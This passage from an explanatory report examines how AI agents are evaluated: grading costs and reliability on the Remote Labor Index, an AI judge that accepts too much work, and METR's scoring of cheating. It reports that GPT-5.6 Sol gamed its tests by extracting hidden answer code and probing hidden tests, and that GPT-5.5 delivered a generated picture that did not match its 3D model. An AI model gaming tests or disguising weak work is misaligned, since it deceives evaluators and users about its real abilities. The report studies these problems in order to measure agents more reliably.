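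Each verdict took 11.4 minutes on average, and each project needed two or three verdicts for a majority. Grading one agent on all 240 projects therefore takes about 91 to 137 hours. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, grading a project costs $11 to $17, whereas the agents' work in the original study cost an average of $2.34 per project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* acknowledges that this makes it hard to test new agents often. Grading was relatively quick because graders could stop at the first fatal flaw, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to take longer as the agents' work improves.

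The reported 94.4% agreement between graders is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because nearly all the work was unacceptable. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The researchers provided better evidence by re-examining all the work that graders had accepted and checking a random pair of human and AI work from each of 50 projects. In those pairs, they found no good work that graders had rejected. That result is still compatible with a false-fail rate of up to 5.8%, which matters because the best agent scored only 2.5%.

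Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for these rates, but with 240 projects, a score of 15.8% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 12% to 21%. Fable 5's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the other two models could easily be.

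Better models account for only part of the rise, because the agents also had more help. In the original study, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each draft until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The results show what agents can do with the best available setup, which is what the Center set out to measure, but they don't show how much each change contributed.

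To reduce the cost of grading, the Center built an AI judge that opens both versions in the relevant applications. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that people accepted. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
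| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its errors in the absolute rates show why each agent needs its own human sample. A correction based on the earlier models would have been close to zero, leaving the estimate for Opus 4.8 about ten points too high.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge can detect the mismatch only by opening the 3D model, and the Center argues that AI judges are weak at operating the software this requires for the same reason the agents are.

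Combining this judge with a smaller human sample would bring little benefit. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted about 45 projects and people accepted 20. Even if the 45 included all 20, the differences between the judge's verdicts and the human ones would have a variance of 0.093, compared with 0.076 for the human verdicts alone. The simple correction would therefore be less precise than using only the human verdicts. The weighted version could still improve precision somewhat, but the Center would benefit more from a judge that detected faked pictures.

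The Remote Labor Index still has sampling bias, even though humans grade it. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end and desktop software because graders couldn't easily examine it on their web platform. They also excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a site's position in search results, and work that requires talking to the client. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect agents that improve on this benchmark and two similar ones to become more useful in practice. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that agents could do a whole job.

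### Deciding what counts as success

A person may also have to decide which results deserve credit at all, and this can change a score far more than a few wrong grades. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a collection of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

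| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had supplied some of those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

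How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For someone deciding whether to give the agent a task, cheating should count as failure, because what matters is how often the agent does what it was asked. Someone worried about what the agent could do if it tried should treat 11.3 hours as a possible underestimate, because the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with work it didn't do.

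Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the agent would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. If the agent cheats mainly when honest work is difficult, the remaining tasks are too easy and the estimate is too high. In this case, leaving out these attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the calculation, which helps explain why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours.

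Choosing a rule before the evaluation prevents the evaluator from picking the most convenient answer, and publishing all three results shows how much the choice matters. The evaluator would still have to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks to find out whether the model could have solved them honestly. The instructions for the rerun would need to state clearly what is forbidden, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats.
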